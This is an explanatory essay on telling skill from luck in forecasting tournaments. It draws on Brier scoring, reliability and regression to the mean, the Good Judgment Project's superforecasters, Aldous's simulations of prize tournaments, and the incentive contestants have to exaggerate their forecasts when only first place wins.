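# Persistence of top performers across rounds as a test of skill

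## What a repeated top finish can show

The winner's result in any scored contest mixes ability with chance. To tell the two apart, people usually look at persistence, the tendency of those who rank high in one round to rank high in a later one. A round is one scored block of fresh tasks, such as a tournament season, a contest or a year of investment returns. Psychologists test forecasters for persistence, and financial economists test fund managers. Anyone who picks an AI system from a leaderboard also has to separate ability from chance.

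The mathematics department at the University of York has run prediction tournaments for football's World Cup and European Championship since 2010. Entrants give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each match. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls winning the first tournament with rough estimates. MacKay's average penalty over 64 matches was 0.298, where 0 is perfect foresight and giving all three outcomes equal probability in every match earns 0.333. The head of department, who took probabilities from the bookmakers' odds, came second, 0.002 behind. MacKay estimates that the winning margin must be about 0.02, ten times as large, for us to be nearly certain that the best forecaster won. MacKay, who did much worse in later tournaments, concluded that the winner "had probably got lucky".

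MacKay suggests that the later results were worse because rivals began to use data from FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, though they also look like luck running out. A winner can fall back because the first result was a fluke or because rivals improved, and one poor finish fits either explanation.

### The Brier score

York's penalty was a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. With more than two outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared differences, which MacKay then halves. If a forecast gives a team a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss, and the team wins,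 the score is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.19.

Forecasters do best on average under this rule by stating the probabilities they believe, but this stops being true when the only prize is for first place. MacKay was leading with a few matches left in 2010 and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. Those just behind a leader have an incentive to exaggerate their probabilities in the hope of overtaking, so a final ranking partly reflects who chose to gamble.

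Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some questions are easier than others. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts the question of whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with the question of whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Anyone who gives Scotland a 1% chance will almost certainly score 0.0001 with no effort, while a careful forecaster who puts Putin at 60% gets 0.16 at best. Whole tournaments can differ in the same way. A forecaster who knows only how often it rains, and gives that figure every day, averages 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. MacKay considered rescaling scores to correct for this and decided there is no fair way to compare tournaments built on different events.

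ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, scores human and AI forecasters on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster (a forecaster picked from the top 2% of a season of the Good Judgment Project, an earlier tournament) scores 68.9, and the best specialised AI forecasters score 68.8. As Harford points out, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones today. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty but says that the adjustment "grows less reliable over time".

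A contestant's score also depends on when they forecast. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Average accuracy rose steadily over the last twelve weeks before a question closed. A contestant who picks easy questions and answers them late can therefore outscore a better forecaster.

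### Skill plus luck

Suppose that everyone does answer the same questions at the same time. Himmelstein and colleagues borrow a model from classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement error in tests:

observed score = skill + luck, or X = T + E

Skill (T) is the stable part of a contestant's results, or what they would average over many rounds. Luck (E) is the part that does not carry over to fresh tasks, and it averages out to zero. Luck includes things like a distracting week or a question that happens to fall in someone's special subject.

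In MacKay's calculation, a hundred events each have a true probability of exactly 50%. A forecaster who knows this and always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, where lower is better. A worse forecaster says 60% each time and scores 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the outcome, for an average of 0.26. The gap in skill is 0.01 a question, while luck moves the worse forecaster's score by 0.1 in either direction. Over a hundred questions the luck mostly cancels, but the worse forecaster still finishes ahead about 16% of the time.

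Test-retest reliability measures how much of a ranking is skill. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in skill:

r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores that is due to skill. If skill has a variance of 4 and luck a variance of 6, r is 0.4. It ranges from 0, when the ranking is all luck, to 1, when luck plays no part. Nobody can observe a contestant's skill, T, but two rounds are enough to estimate r, because it equals the correlation between contestants' scores in those rounds. A contestant's two scores are T + E₁ and T + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are luck. The scores have only T in common, so their covariance is Var(T). Each score has a standard deviation of √(Var(T) + Var(E)), and dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)), which is r.

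The correlation between two rounds equals their reliability only under conditions that real contests often don't meet. One is that the rounds are equally noisy. If a short season with a reliability of 0.4 is followed by a long one with a reliability of 0.9, the correlation between them is the square root of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.6, which is not the reliability of either season.

Luck in one round also has to be independent of luck in the next. Jerker Denrell, a professor of behavioural science at Warwick Business School, told Harvard Business Review, in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), that in many settings "luck breeds more luck": a firm that has a lucky year starts the next with an advantage. Similarly, a forecaster who always bets on the status quo will look good through two quiet years for the same reason both times. When luck carries over, the correlation between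 rounds is higher than the share due to skill.

The last condition is that skill relative to the field stays the same, since contests rank people against each other. MacKay's case doesn't meet this condition, because MacKay may have been forecasting as well as ever while competitors bought better maps. If skill in one round correlates at only 0.75 with skill in the next, results with a reliability of 0.4 will correlate at 0.3 between rounds.

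### Regression to the mean

Take a field with a reliability of 0.4 and a contestant who scores two standard deviations above the average, which puts them in roughly the top 2%. What should one expect next time? On average 40% of such a lead is skill, or 0.8 standard deviations, and the other 1.2 is luck. The skill comes back in the next round and the luck, on average, does not. The best prediction is therefore r times the first score:

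expected next score = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average

This is regression to the mean, in which extreme scorers move towards the average in the next round because luck affected their first scores. A contestant at +0.8 has beaten about 79% of the field but is still a long way from the top. The contestant has not become worse, and the drop can be explained without pressure or complacency. On the same assumptions, someone two standard deviations below average will also move towards the average, scoring 0.8 below it in the next round.

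The 0.8 is only an average. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, the contestant has about an 81% chance of finishing above the middle of the field again and just under a 10% chance of matching or beating the first score. So even in a contest that involves a fair amount of skill, a champion will usually do well the next time, but not as well as before.

### What chance alone would produce

Most popular accounts of persistence count repeated top finishes, which is simpler than computing correlations. Interpreting the count requires knowing how many repeats luck alone would produce. If results are all luck, a finish in the top 2% has no bearing on the next round, so on average 2% of those contestants will repeat. Likewise, a quarter of the contestants in the top quarter will stay there for the next round, and 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% will stay for two more rounds. Among a thousand funds whose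 results are all luck, about 15 or 16 will finish in the top quarter three years in a row.

A skilful field produces a lower repeat rate than most people would guess. On the bell-curve assumption, a reliability of 0.4 means that about 12% of the top 2% repeat, which is six times the chance rate. At a reliability of 0.8, about 42% repeat. A contest can therefore mostly measure skill even if most of last year's top performers fail to repeat.

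A top performer can repeat by chance. In a field of 500, the top 2% is ten people, and if all of them are guessing, at least one will still repeat about 18% of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions open to people and machines, with the standings midway through the summer one. Two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, while another AI forecaster, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to fortieth. The number of repeats expected by chance depends on the size of the field. For a top ten, it is one on average in a field of 100 and 0.2 in a field of 500. Four repeats are well above both figures, though the summer results were still provisional.

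A long run of high finishes in a big field is much harder to put down to luck than a single win. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that Peter Wildeford came first of 2,975 in a forecasting contest that the blog ran with Metaculus, after years of regularly making the top 20 or so. A guesser would have about a 1 in 150 chance of reaching the top 20 in a field that size, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing so in two given contests in a row. The win alone is weaker evidence of skill than the earlier high finishes, because one of the 2,975 had to come first.

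### Three readings of the same evidence

Many researchers who study forecasters think repeated top finishes show skill. Himmelstein and colleagues treat forecasting skill as a relatively stable trait because people with a record of accuracy tend to stay accurate. Superforecasters are the best-known example in the field. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines talent as consistently strong performance relative to others, over enough questions that luck counts for little. On this view, a repeated top finish indicates skill, provided it covers enough questions.

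Others conclude from the same leaderboards that most winners were lucky. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers contests of around a hundred questions. In a match between two people, the more accurate forecaster will probably win. With a large and varied field, Aldous's simulations show that the overall winner is less likely to be one of the most accurate forecasters than intuition suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *who predicted 2022* describes its 508 entries as "508 lottery tickets" for beating the prediction markets by coincidence, although it also credits the winner with a great deal of skill. If all 508 had been equally good, the best score would typically have been about three standard deviations above the average, which would look like exceptional skill to anyone who saw only that entry. On this view, forecasters may still differ in skill, but first place is a poor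 way to detect those differences.

A more radical view is that in some settings the presence or absence of repeats is a poor measure of skill. The investment researcher Michael Mauboussin calls one reason the paradox of skill, which Columbia Business School illustrates with basketball. LeBron James would beat any child on a playground on skill alone, but against professionals close to his own level a few lucky shots are more likely to settle the game. As everyone in a field gets better, the gaps between them shrink, and luck decides more of the results. In the formula for r, Var(T) falls while Var(E) stays the same. Because r depends on the spread of skill and not its average level, ten superb forecasters of equal ability would have a reliability of zero, as would ten people flipping coins. Repeats can also occur without superior skill. Denrell's point about luck that feeds on itself is that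 a lucky firm can go on winning for years without being any better than its rivals.

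## The case for skill: forecasters in the Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The project followed thousands of volunteers over four seasons, picked out the best after each one and recorded how they did next. These top forecasters kept doing well, and did better than the project's own correlation between seasons predicts. The reasons for that affect how much their record proves about skill.

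### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year. Good Judgment competed for two more years against control groups and intelligence analysts.

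A season lasted about nine months. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the four seasons had 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that favoured their own forecasters. A typical question stayed open for about three months. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities as often as they liked. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season received a $150 or $250 gift certificate, regardless of accuracy.

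The project's Brier score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the scale in the rain example. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Because forecasters chose their own questions, the researchers usually standardised the scores by measuring how many standard deviations each forecaster's score was from the question's average.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that the researchers ran inside the tournament. In the first season they randomly assigned people to twelve groups. The groups differed in training (none, or one of two 45-minute courses) and in how people worked: alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, in teams, or as traders in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. After the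 season the researchers put the five best forecasters from each group, 60 people they called superforecasters, into five elite teams of twelve. In later seasons they again promoted the top 2% of each group.

### The researchers' case

Mellers and Tetlock's team treated the second season as a test of luck. Lucky forecasters would regress to the mean, while skilled ones would stay ahead and might even improve with better teammates. The 60 superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. Their average Brier score was 0.25 in the first week of a question, against 0.40 for trained forecasters in ordinary teams, and 0.07 in the last week, against 0.16. Mellers and colleagues found "no evidence" of regression to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the same thing happened two years in a row.

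Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calls both figures particularly impressive because some volunteers must have had less time or interest in the second year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) uses the figures to answer the suspicion that superforecasters were just lucky. It argues that if a large troop of chimps picked shares by throwing darts, one would find a huge winner by chance, but nobody should expect the same chimp to do it again.

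A less famous result is stronger evidence of skill because it excludes the superforecasters, who worked in elite teams. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 other people who took part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 predictions. After the first 25 questions had closed, of which the forecasters had answered 15 on average, the researchers picked the 100 most accurate people and the 100 least accurate. Over the next 174 questions, the two groups stayed 0.54 apart on the standardised score. About fifteen answers per person were therefore enough to identify a difference in accuracy that lasted two years.

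Some of that difference came from the experimental conditions. People in teams were more accurate, and most of them were still in teams in the second season, so team members were probably overrepresented among the best 100. The correlation with accuracy was 0.30 for team membership and 0.17 for training. Squared, these correlations explain about 9% and 3% of the variance in accuracy, which leaves most of it to other causes.

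### Lower figures outside the elite

Atanasov and colleagues measured persistence among the forecasters who never reached the elite. They correlated forecasters' percentile ranks within their own groups in one season with their ranks in the next. In polls, where people state probabilities and receive Brier scores, the correlation was 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. In prediction markets, which ranked people by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. They had expected the market rankings to be less reliable, because one large bet can determine a trader's result for the season.

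All four correlations are clearly above zero, so there was some skill in both systems, but they are far below 0.65. At a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier example, about 12% of the top 2% would finish there again, and at 0.2 only about 5% would.

Other analyses produced higher figures. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* reviews one in which researchers split the questions of each of 515 solo forecasters from the project at random into two halves, and found a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. Mellers and colleagues had earlier calculated an internal consistency of 0.88 for their 743 forecasters. This statistic estimates how closely the forecasters' ranking would match their ranking on a second, equally long set of questions.

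| Correlation | What it compares | Who is in it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | Accuracy across all questions (internal consistency) | 743 people active in both of the first two seasons | Mellers and colleagues |
| 0.75 | Two random halves of a person's questions | 515 solo forecasters | *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* |
| 0.65 | One year's accuracy with the next year's | All forecasters | AI Impacts, from Tetlock and Gardner |
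| 0.37 and 0.44 | Poll rank in one season with rank in the next | Ordinary forecasters, 412 and 244 people | Atanasov and colleagues |
| 0.25 and 0.18 | Market rank in one season with rank in the next | Ordinary traders, 237 and 508 people | Atanasov and colleagues |

### Why the correlations differ

The top two rows measure consistency within one period, not persistence across rounds. When researchers split a person's questions at random, both halves cover the same months. If the person had plenty of free time that year, or if the year's events suited their habits, their accuracy rises in both halves. The 0.75 therefore shows that accuracy on some questions predicts accuracy on others in the same period, but not whether it lasts into a new season.

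The gap between 0.75 and 0.88 is about what one would expect from the difference in the number of questions. The 515 forecasters had answered 113 questions each on average, so each half had about 56. Longer tests are more reliable, and the standard formula for test length (Spearman–Brown) turns 0.75 for half the questions into 0.86 for all of them. That is close to the 0.88 for the 743 forecasters, who had answered 121 questions each on average.

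It is harder to explain why the year-to-year correlation is 0.65 in the book but about 0.4 in Atanasov and colleagues' polls. The second analysis leaves out everyone the project promoted, which narrows the range of ability and lowers the correlation, but only slightly. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65, removing the top 2% in the first year lowers the correlation to about 0.63, and removing the top 5% lowers it to 0.61.

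Atanasov and colleagues' scoring method probably matters more. They used the leaderboard's rule, which gave forecasters the group's average score on any question they skipped. In the third season, a forecaster who answered 25 of the 147 questions would have received average scores on the other 122. Such a forecaster's rank depends on those 25 questions and can easily change from one season to the next.

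People who forecast terribly every year also raise a correlation of scores a lot, but a correlation of ranks only a little. Among the 743 people Mellers and colleagues studied, the best forecaster was about two standard deviations better than the average and the worst was about four and a half standard deviations worse. If consistently terrible forecasters raised the 0.65 correlation, it overstates how persistent performance was among the top forecasters.

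Atanasov and colleagues ranked people within their experimental groups. If the 0.65 instead pools the groups, it includes the lasting advantage of teamwork or training. I would not treat either figure as the true one. The leaderboard's measure gives about 0.4 without the elite, and better measurement of keener forecasters would give a higher figure.

In a later tournament, the consistency of forecasters' performance varied with who took part. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* reports that Himmelstein and colleagues compared performance on two sets of questions and found a correlation of 0.36 among 326 volunteers and 0.54 among 547 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

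### Can a correlation of 0.65 keep 70% of the elite?

The book's two figures, a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and a 70% repeat rate among the top 2%, are inconsistent if nothing else changed between the years. If scores in both years follow a bell curve, the cutoff for the top 2% is 2.05 standard deviations above the average, and the average member of that group scores 2.42. With a correlation of 0.65, that group's expected score the next year is 0.65 × 2.42 = 1.57, which beats 94% of the field but misses the cutoff. Some members would still clear it by luck, for a repeat rate of about 27%. A 70% repeat rate would require a correlation of about 0.95.

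If the correlation were 0.65, 70% of the superforecasters would rank in about the top 12% of the next year's field. That would still be impressive, but it is a looser standard than the one they met to become superforecasters.

One possible explanation is that forecasters did not need another top finish to keep their elite status. Atanasov and colleagues write that superforecasters stayed in the elite unless they dropped out or asked to leave. If the 70% counts people who stayed under that rule, it measures willingness to stay rather than skill. But the retention rates were somewhat higher than 70%. Of the 60 superforecasters in the second season, 49 (82%) were in the elite teams in the third, and 107 of the 126 in the third season (85%) continued into the fourth. Neither AI Impacts nor Slate Star Codex explains what a forecaster had to do to count towards the 70%, so it is unclear how strongly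 the figure supports the case for skill.

The elite teams are a better explanation for the lack of regression. Superforecasters earned their first score in an ordinary group and their second in an elite team, so the two seasons tested them under different conditions. On the figures above, the average superforecaster should have fallen by 0.85 standard deviations. For the group not to fall at all, the elite teams must have added about that much, and a gain of 0.9 would also bring the repeat rate up to 70%.

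An effect of that size is believable. The researchers had assigned people to ordinary teams at random, and the correlation of 0.30 between team membership and accuracy means that these teams raised accuracy by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Only three of the twelve groups in the first season worked in teams, so 45 of the first 60 superforecasters were joining a team for the first time. Their new teammates were the best forecasters in the project.

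Superforecasters also worked much harder than other people. In the second season they made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions against 61. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect of the elite teams and the "exalted title" to a steroid injection. Some of that effort was probably there before, since people who update often on one set of questions also do so on another. That part counts as skill in the sense of a stable part of someone's results, but the effort that came from the title and the teammates would disappear if the project took them away.

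The comparison group also changed. In the first season, a solo forecaster had to beat about 180 other solo forecasters, the least accurate kind of forecaster. In the second season, the ordinary forecasters no longer included the 60 best, so it was easier to stay ahead of them.

Dropout may also have made performance look more persistent. The second season began with 1,648 people, 86% of whom were returning, so only about 63% of the original 2,246 came back. Any correlation between seasons covers only those who returned, so it leaves out people who had lost interest and whose scores would probably have dropped.

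The claim of no regression also describes the group's average, while the 70% describes individuals. In a blog post accompanying its review, AI Impacts mentions "some regression to the mean" in the same sentence as the 70%. Both claims can be true, because the average need not fall when 30% of the elite lose their place if the rest improve enough in their new teams.

### Discovered or created

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, the project's researchers list four mutually reinforcing explanations for superforecasters' performance: cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation and commitment, and enriched environments. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The size of each part matters to any organisation that wants to copy the method, because it can run a contest and hire the winners if the project mainly discovered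 talent, but also has to build the teams if the project mainly created it.

The researchers could have separated the two by promoting a random half of the top 2% and leaving the other half where they were. Instead, they promoted the top performers together, which made sense for a team trying to win a tournament, so the evidence on this question is indirect.

Scores from the second season give a rough estimate of how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from ordinary teamwork. Trained people working alone averaged 0.42 in the first week of a question, 0.36 in the middle two weeks and 0.24 in the last week. Superforecasters averaged 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07, which is 0.17 better in each period. Trained people in ordinary teams averaged 0.40, 0.28 and 0.16, so ordinary teamwork accounts for 0.02 of the gap in the first week and 0.08, or nearly half, in the later periods. The rest must come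 from better forecasters, better teammates or more effort.

A study summarised on the blog Entropic Thoughts supports the same conclusion. The baseline group scored 0.21, people with training and a team scored 0.14, and superforecasters scored 0.08. So training and teams account for a little over half of the gap between the baseline group and superforecasters.

In the third season, all the superforecasters worked in elite teams. Atanasov and colleagues compared those who had already spent a season in these teams with those the project had just promoted. The returning superforecasters had Brier scores 0.025 lower (standard error 0.008) than newcomers from the solo polls, who averaged 0.196. This is an advantage of about 13%.

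This gap looks like evidence for cultivation, but selection could also have produced it. Both groups had qualified by the same rule, and neither was judged on the season in which it qualified, so selection alone would seem to predict a tie. The returning group also had one more year of practice alongside other top forecasters. However, the newcomers came from a field that had already lost its 60 best people, and the returning group had lost 11 of its 60 members, who may have been the less committed ones.

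The project chose the newcomers from prediction markets by their earnings, which had a correlation of only about 0.2 between seasons, so this group should have included more people who had simply been lucky. Yet in the elite teams they did as well as the newcomers from polls, perhaps because working in those teams made up for the weaker selection. There were only 21 of these traders, however, so the comparison could easily miss a modest gap.

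By the fourth season the project had enough superforecasters to compare whole crowds. Some worked in elite teams and others traded in their own market, and the researchers compared each elite crowd with an ordinary one more than three times its size. Across 136 questions, the elite crowds' combined forecasts had 21% lower Brier scores overall. In polls, the crowd of 139 superforecasters scored 0.156 and the crowd of 430 ordinary forecasters scored 0.203. In markets, the crowd of 122 superforecasters scored 0.173 and the crowd of 404 ordinary traders scored 0.215.

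The market result is the best evidence I know of in these papers for discovery. Traders in the elite market beat the ordinary market by 20%, although they worked independently and 100 of the 122 had only just been promoted, so had never been in an elite team. Their advantage therefore did not come from a year of discussion with other superforecasters.

Poor handling of the ordinary crowd's forecasts also doesn't easily explain the result for polls. The project's formula for combining forecasts already gave the most accurate ordinary forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. An unweighted average of the superforecasters' forecasts still had a Brier score 15% lower than the ordinary crowd's weighted forecast. Any two of the elite teams, 24 to 28 people in total, would have beaten that weighted forecast.

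Several things weaken the 21% as evidence of skill. The researchers did not assign people to the elite at random, and 62% of the ordinary forecasters had only joined that season, so part of the gap is between veterans and beginners. Elite forecasters also had the title and invitations to workshops with their travel paid. A crowd's accuracy is also weak evidence of whether any one member would repeat a top finish, since pooling cancels out much individual luck. The fourth season does show that choosing people by their past results mattered more than the choice between a market and a poll, which made no significant difference.

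### Later records, and who published them

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from the people who ran the project. This is less of a problem than it might be, because IARPA set the questions and rival teams competed on the same ones for the first two seasons. The later evidence is more of a concern, because Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, published the largest follow-up. Krueger's *Getting It Righter* describes Tetlock and Mellers founding the company in 2015.

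*Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) compares 219 superforecasters with 14,179 other people on 108 questions. Good Judgment Inc. had posted these questions over six years both to its superforecasters and on Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can forecast. Karvetski compared only forecasts made on the same question and the same day, so neither group could gain by waiting for more news. The superforecasters' average score was 0.166, which was 35.9% lower than the others' 0.259 (lower is better). When Karvetski pooled each group's forecasts, the difference shrank to 25.1%.

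The matching by day is a real strength, but the comparison group is weak. Members of the public had answered fewer than three of the questions each, while superforecasters had answered 25 and updated their forecasts far more often. A test of the selection rule would need to compare superforecasters with the people who finished just outside the top 2%, who are harder to beat than casual visitors to a website. The 219 also include elite forecasters whom the company identified later, so the paper does not follow the original group. It shows that a selected and experienced group was still well ahead of the public in 2021, but not how many of the 60 people from the first season would have qualified again.

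*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a tournament, CSET Foretell, in which a team labelled "top forecasters" lost to another team whose relative Brier score was four times better. The reviewers, who are forecasters themselves, nonetheless say that they have "first-hand experience about superforecasting being real". One tournament is weak evidence, but it shows that the label does not guarantee a good result.

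The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench is more recent, based on answers they gave in 2024, and a research institute published it. But it is a single score for a group. Like Karvetski's comparison, it does not follow the same individuals from one season to the next, which the correlations of 0.65 and 0.4 do.

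## The case for luck: winners of forecasting contests

The Good Judgment Project promoted its best forecasters in groups of sixty or more, and those groups stayed ahead. Most contests recognize only one winner, or perhaps the top five. A finish that high is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because chance can put an average forecaster first in a large field and a prize for first place encourages people to make risky forecasts.

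### Aldous's paradox

Aldous simulated forecasting tournaments in which he knew the true probability of every event and exactly how good each contestant was. Each tournament had 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each contestant had a fixed typical error, σ, and forecast either p + σ or p − σ, with equal chance, for an event with true probability p. For example, a contestant with σ = 0.1 would put a 45% event at either 35% or 55%. Aldous entered 300 contestants with errors spaced evenly from 0 to 0.3, so the best gave the right probability every time and the worst was usually off by 30 percentage points. The contestant with the lowest total of squared errors won.

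In contests between two people, the more accurate one usually won. A contestant with an error of 0.1 beat one with 0.15 about 78% of the time and one with 0.2 about 92% of the time. But in the full field of 300, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

The best forecasters give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score, as if they were a single entry. Contestants ranked around 100th in skill give more varied answers. Most of them score worse as a result, but there are many of them, and a few make errors that happen to be in the direction of the outcome, which can put them ahead of the best forecasters.

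Simple algebra shows why the winners come from around 100th place in accuracy. On one question, a contestant's squared error minus a perfect forecaster's is σ² ± 2σ(x − p), where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The σ² is the penalty for inaccuracy, and the rest is luck, which averages out to zero. Over Aldous's 100 questions, the penalty adds up to 100σ² points, while luck has a standard deviation of about 8.2σ points. In a field of 300, about two contestants will have luck at least 2.5 standard deviations better than average. The table shows how far ahead of a perfect forecaster that much luck would put contestants of different accuracy.

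| Typical error (σ) | Rank in accuracy | Average cost of errors | Gain from luck | Lead over a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10th | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 50th | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 100th | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | 200th | 4.00 | 4.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 300th | 9.00 | 6.14 | −2.86 |

Doubling a contestant's error doubles the possible gain from luck but quadruples the penalty. The most accurate contestants can gain almost nothing from luck, and the least accurate are penalized more than even a very lucky tournament can make up for.

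The result does not depend on the coin toss. When Aldous instead drew each error at random from a range, the effect was stronger, and the ten best scorers showed a pattern similar to the winner's.

### When the best forecasters do win

The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous simulated fields in which the best contestant had an error of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win, as one would expect. The table suggests that this is because luck helps most at an error of about 0.1, so once everyone's error is at least that large, any further inaccuracy hurts a contestant's chances overall. Even then, the winners were less concentrated among the very best than one might have guessed.

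Real forecasters are probably closer to the less accurate fields. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports a Brier score of 0.21 for one forecaster on 32 yes-or-no questions, and 0.17 for the crowd's combined forecast. If the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the gap of 0.04 would be σ², so the forecaster's typical error would be 0.2. This estimate is rough, because luck could easily move the gap by 0.03 on so few questions. But the forecaster finished 218th of 4,557, and a field whose top 5% have errors of 0.2 is unlikely to contain many near-perfect forecasters.

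More questions also help, because the expected penalty for errors grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. With 400 questions instead of 100, the error size that gives a forecaster the best chance of winning falls from about 0.10 to 0.05, which corresponds to around the 50th most accurate forecaster in Aldous's original field.

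A narrower range of ability makes finding the best forecaster harder but also less important. The table implies that if errors in the simulation ran only from 0 to 0.1, the least accurate contestants would be the most likely to win. But picking one of them over a perfect forecaster would worsen the score by just one point on a total of about 17.

Aldous considers it especially unrealistic to assume that contestants make their errors independently. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. A field of 300 therefore contains far fewer than 300 independent guesses, and the winner may be whoever departed from the crowd on the few questions where it was badly wrong.

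### Prizes for first place reward exaggeration

Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, won the blog Astral Codex Ten's 2022 contest, which had 508 entrants and 71 questions. Kupyn told Astral Codex Ten that other entrants seemed to be underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which would also upset their forecasts for inflation and asset prices. Kupyn therefore gave more extreme answers on all of these linked questions, reasoning that "last place was no worse than second". Kupyn expected to have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

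*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how exaggerating a forecast can improve the chance of winning a contest. Two people forecast one event, and the better score wins the prize. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Bob reports 90%. If Ann reports 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. By her own beliefs, exaggerating quadruples her chance of the prize, even though it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18.

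Some contestants admit to choosing their forecasts to win rather than to be accurate. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth in the 2022 contest, entered under a long pseudonym explaining that the forecasts were deliberately overconfident. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 370*, one of the 2024 prize winners says they "prioritized winning over platonic accuracy" and made their real predictions more extreme. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

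A strong favourite has the opposite incentive, and adding questions does not remove it. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) consider a forecaster who knows that each event has a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. A favourite who says 90% beats the rivals if more than 70% of the events happen, but one who says 70% wins if more than 60% do. Saying 70% gives a worse average score but a better chance of winning. MacKay reasoned the same way when protecting a lead in 2010. Monroe and colleagues find that both forecasters in a two-person contest will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure what the other will say.

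Gambling by contestants makes a ranking less useful as a test of skill. When a gambler and an honest forecaster get the same score, more of the gambler's score is due to luck, so the gambler should fall further in the next round.

### Rules that reward honesty

Paying everyone according to their own score would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule can always make honesty the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine who wins. They propose a lottery in which every forecaster starts with an equal chance of the prize, and the organiser raises or lowers that chance according to how the forecaster's score compares with the average of the others' scores.

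In the earlier example, Ann would have a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly said 80%, and a 49.4% chance if she said 95%. Honesty now gives her a slightly better chance, but the prize is close to a coin toss. In a field of 300, nobody's chance can exceed 1 in 150, however accurate they are.

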